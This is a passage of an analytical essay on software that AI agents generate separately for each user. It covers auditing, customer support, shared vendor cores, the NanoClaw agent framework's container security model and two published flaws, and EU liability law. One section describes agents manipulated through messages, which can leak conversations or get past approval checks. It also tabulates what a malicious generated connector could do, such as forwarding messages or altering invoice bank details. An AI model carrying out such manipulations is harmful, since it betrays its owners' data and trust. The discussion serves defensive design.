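NanoClaw's records partly meet these demands. The commit and hash identify the code, the update runs the tests, and the owner has to confirm the changes. But the record has no field for who confirmed them. Owners can also write the record by hand as a last resort, so it is more useful for catching accidents than as evidence for an auditor. And an investigation may begin months later, after the owner has deleted old backups. A regulated firm would need to keep the source code, test results and approvals where the people running the program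 cannot change them.

An organization could also avoid the problem by having an agent build the software only once. Suppose a bank wants to run whenwords on 100 servers. If an agent writes the library separately on each server, Kruger is right, and the bank has 100 programs to explain. If an agent writes it once, the bank can freeze that source, test it, have a named person approve it, and install the same copy everywhere. The code is then no harder to account for than any other internal program. Kruger objects to generating code at every installation, which doesn't rule out having an agent write it once.

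That solution is not available to a vendor whose customers each want a different program.

### Supporting a program that only one customer has

Breunig imagines a company that ships its product as a skill, from which each customer's agent builds a version to suit their systems. A customer reports that exporting a file fails. Support staff could build the product again from the same skill, but they would get a different program, which might not have the fault. They could also improve the specification, add tests and ask the customer to rebuild everything. Breunig doubts that this would be acceptable, and expects copies to differ more as specifications get longer.

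The staff have a better chance if the customer has frozen the source and can send it with the settings and the file that caused the failure. They can then run the same program, but they first have to understand code that nobody at the company has seen. The source or the file may also contain information that the customer can't share.

Alternatively, the customer's own agent could reduce the problem to a small example with an input, the expected result and the actual result. The company can run that example on its own copies. If those copies fail too, the skill probably has a gap, and correcting it will help other customers. If they all pass, the fault is probably in that customer's code, and the company's work helps only that customer.

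Some online commentators quoted by LeadDev think companies may like this arrangement because it makes the customer responsible for maintaining and fixing the program. Willison thinks ordinary users won't accept that responsibility, and that their refusal will stop the practice from becoming normal.

### A shared core with generated extensions

Willison's alternative is to pay a vendor for the parts where mistakes do serious harm and generate the rest. In LeadDev's report, the vendor supplies a backend (the part that stores data and enforces rules) with backups, rollback, security audits and a single company login. The customer's agent then builds whatever interface the customer wants on top of it.

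The arrangement works well if the core checks every request. Suppose a company's holiday-booking system lets employees see only their own requests, and an agent builds one employee a calendar that mistakenly requests everyone's holidays. The core rejects the request, and the employee gets an error message instead of other people's data. The vendor can also fix a flaw in the backend once for all customers. Support staff can try the same request without the calendar to find out which part is at fault.

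NanoClaw applies the same idea to AI agents, and assumes that an attacker will eventually manipulate one of them through a message. NanoClaw's *Security model* describes the limits that apply when this happens:

- Each active session runs in its own container. It can see its session folder, a workspace that it shares with related sessions, and some read-only code, plus any other folders that the owner has allowed.
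- The agent never has real passwords or keys in the standard setup. A gateway outside the container adds them to outgoing requests, so an agent can use an account but cannot copy the key.
- Owners can block all internet access except through the gateway. This is off by default because some tools stop working.
- Certain actions, such as installing new packages, wait for a person's approval. If no approver is reachable, NanoClaw refuses the request.

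All of these depend on the core being sound, and it has not always been. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7875* (2026), published in May, describes a flaw with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. In version 1.2.0 and earlier, a manipulated agent could read files outside its container and in some cases delete folders. OSV's *CVE-2026-56402* (2026) reports that before version 2.1.17, the approval step didn't check whether the person answering was allowed to approve, so an attacker who knew a request's identifier could approve it.

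These flaws are a reason to keep the core small and have experts examine it closely. They also support Willison's proposal, because each had a public number and a range of affected versions, so owners could find out whether they needed a fix. Nobody would have published an advisory for the same mistakes in code generated for a single owner.

### A connector that misuses messages

NanoClaw's containers confine its agents, but not its messaging connectors. The Telegram skill copies the connector into the main program, which runs outside the containers and is treated as trusted. A harmful line in a generated connector could therefore read any file the main program can. The skill itself is not confined either, since it runs with all the permissions of the owner's coding agent. NanoClaw advises owners to read untrusted skills before running them.

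Suppose an owner goes further and puts a generated Telegram connector in its own container. The connector can read and write one folder, connect only to Telegram's servers, and exchange messages with the core. The table lists some things a harmful connector might try.

| Attempt | Does the container prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Read the owner's login keys | Yes, the connector cannot open that folder |
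| Upload messages to a stranger's server | Yes, it can connect only to Telegram |
| Forward every message to a stranger's Telegram account | No |
| Change the bank details in an incoming invoice | No |
| Hide all messages from one person | No |

The last three use only the permissions the connector needs to read messages, send messages and pass text to the core. The container can't check whether the owner wanted to send a given message.

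Checking each recipient against the owner's list would stop the forwarding to a stranger, but the connector could still send a private conversation to the owner's work group if that group is on the list. NanoClaw has the same limit. According to its documentation, a manipulated agent can leak one conversation into another chat that it is supposed to serve.

The owner could also approve every outgoing message by hand. For requests that use a stored key, NanoClaw's gateway can already show an approver the address and a preview of the content. At ten seconds each, approving 200 messages a day would take about 33 minutes, and most people would soon approve without reading. Manual approval also wouldn't help with the altered invoice, because that message is incoming.

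Changing what the owner generates is safer. If the core includes a shared, reviewed connector, a personal extension might only control how messages look on screen. The core could give it the text and display the result, so the extension would need no network access. It could still display the wrong bank details, but it could no longer send anything to anyone. The owner gives up some freedom, because an agent could no longer add an unusual chat service without someone reviewing the connector.

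### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

If a flaw in a per-user build causes harm, the author of the specification, the provider of the model and the user could each blame the others. Stanford Law School asks who is responsible in the case of StrongDM's software, whose code no person reads, and finds that the people who wrote existing liability rules did not anticipate such products. The standard contract terms that exclude a software company's liability also haven't changed, although companies drafted them for software that people wrote and reviewed.

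In Europe, responsibility depends largely on who counts as a manufacturer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including software sold by itself. It entered into force on 10 December 2024 but applies in stages. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the duty to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting began on 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

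The Act applies to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even if they are free. Charging for support can make an activity commercial if the price exceeds costs, and so can using the product to sell other services. The Act generally doesn't cover free and open-source software that its manufacturer doesn't earn money from. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that the European Commission confirmed this in its guidance of July 2026.

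**The author of the specification.** Breunig gives whenwords away, so the Act probably places no duties on him. Its application is less clear if a company sells a specification like SPEC.md, a case the Act's definitions don't mention. The Act defines a product with digital elements as a software or hardware product, and software as computer code, which a specification written in prose doesn't contain. The company could therefore argue that it sells a document, but a regulator could reply that the customer is paying for a working program and that the agent only delivers it.

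NanoClaw ships code, so it is clearly software. Whether the Act applies depends on whether NanoClaw's company earns money from it. The $12 million the company has raised doesn't settle this, because how a manufacturer finances development is irrelevant under the Act. If the company doesn't earn money from NanoClaw, it might still count as an "open-source software steward", which has lighter duties.

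Someone who has an agent build a program for their own use doesn't supply it to anybody, so they have no duties as a manufacturer under the Act. This changes if they sell it. If a consultant's agent builds a different booking system for each of 50 shops, the consultant supplies 50 products and has to make sure that vulnerabilities in them are handled effectively during what the European Union calls the support period. The consultant will need to know which products have a given flaw, which is a strong commercial reason to build all 50 on a shared core.

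A model provider that sells a coding agent can have duties for that agent as a software product. It is unsettled whether the code the agent writes for a customer also counts as the provider's product. The user chose the task and runs the code, but the provider's model wrote all of it.

It is also unclear whether an agent's later changes count as a "substantial modification", which can create new obligations. The Commission's guidance discusses the term, but Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* notes that the guidance isn't binding and that only the Court of Justice can decide definitively.

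### Compensation and medical software

The Cyber Resilience Act sets duties for manufacturers, while the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) deals with compensation. The directive, which member states must put into national law, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

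The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. A wrong date on an invoice causes only financial loss, so a whenwords user could not claim for it under these rules.

The Directive's recitals distinguish products from information, and give mere source code as an example of information. A specification alone looks even more like information, which would help its author avoid liability. But a court might treat the specification as a product if a company advertised it as a finished application and included a prompt that builds it. The Directive can also hold a manufacturer liable for failing to provide a safety update that was within its control. It is unclear whether a company controls updates to a program that only the customer's agent can change.

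Steptoe's *CRA Countdown* (2026) lists medical devices among the exceptions to the Cyber Resilience Act. They have their own law, the Medical Device Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2017/745), under which software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. The manufacturer needs technical documentation and clinical evidence before selling the software, and must monitor it afterwards.

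If a company sold only a specification for an app that calculates insulin doses, it would have no finished program to test before the sale, and each customer's copy could calculate or display doses differently. It could reduce both problems by selling the calculation and the dose display as one fixed, tested core and letting agents build only features such as a diary. A hospital that has an agent build the calculator for its own patients may be able to use the Regulation's exemption for devices made in-house, whose conditions include documenting the design. A patient who builds one at home for personal use gets little protection from the rules for selling devices, because nobody has sold anything.
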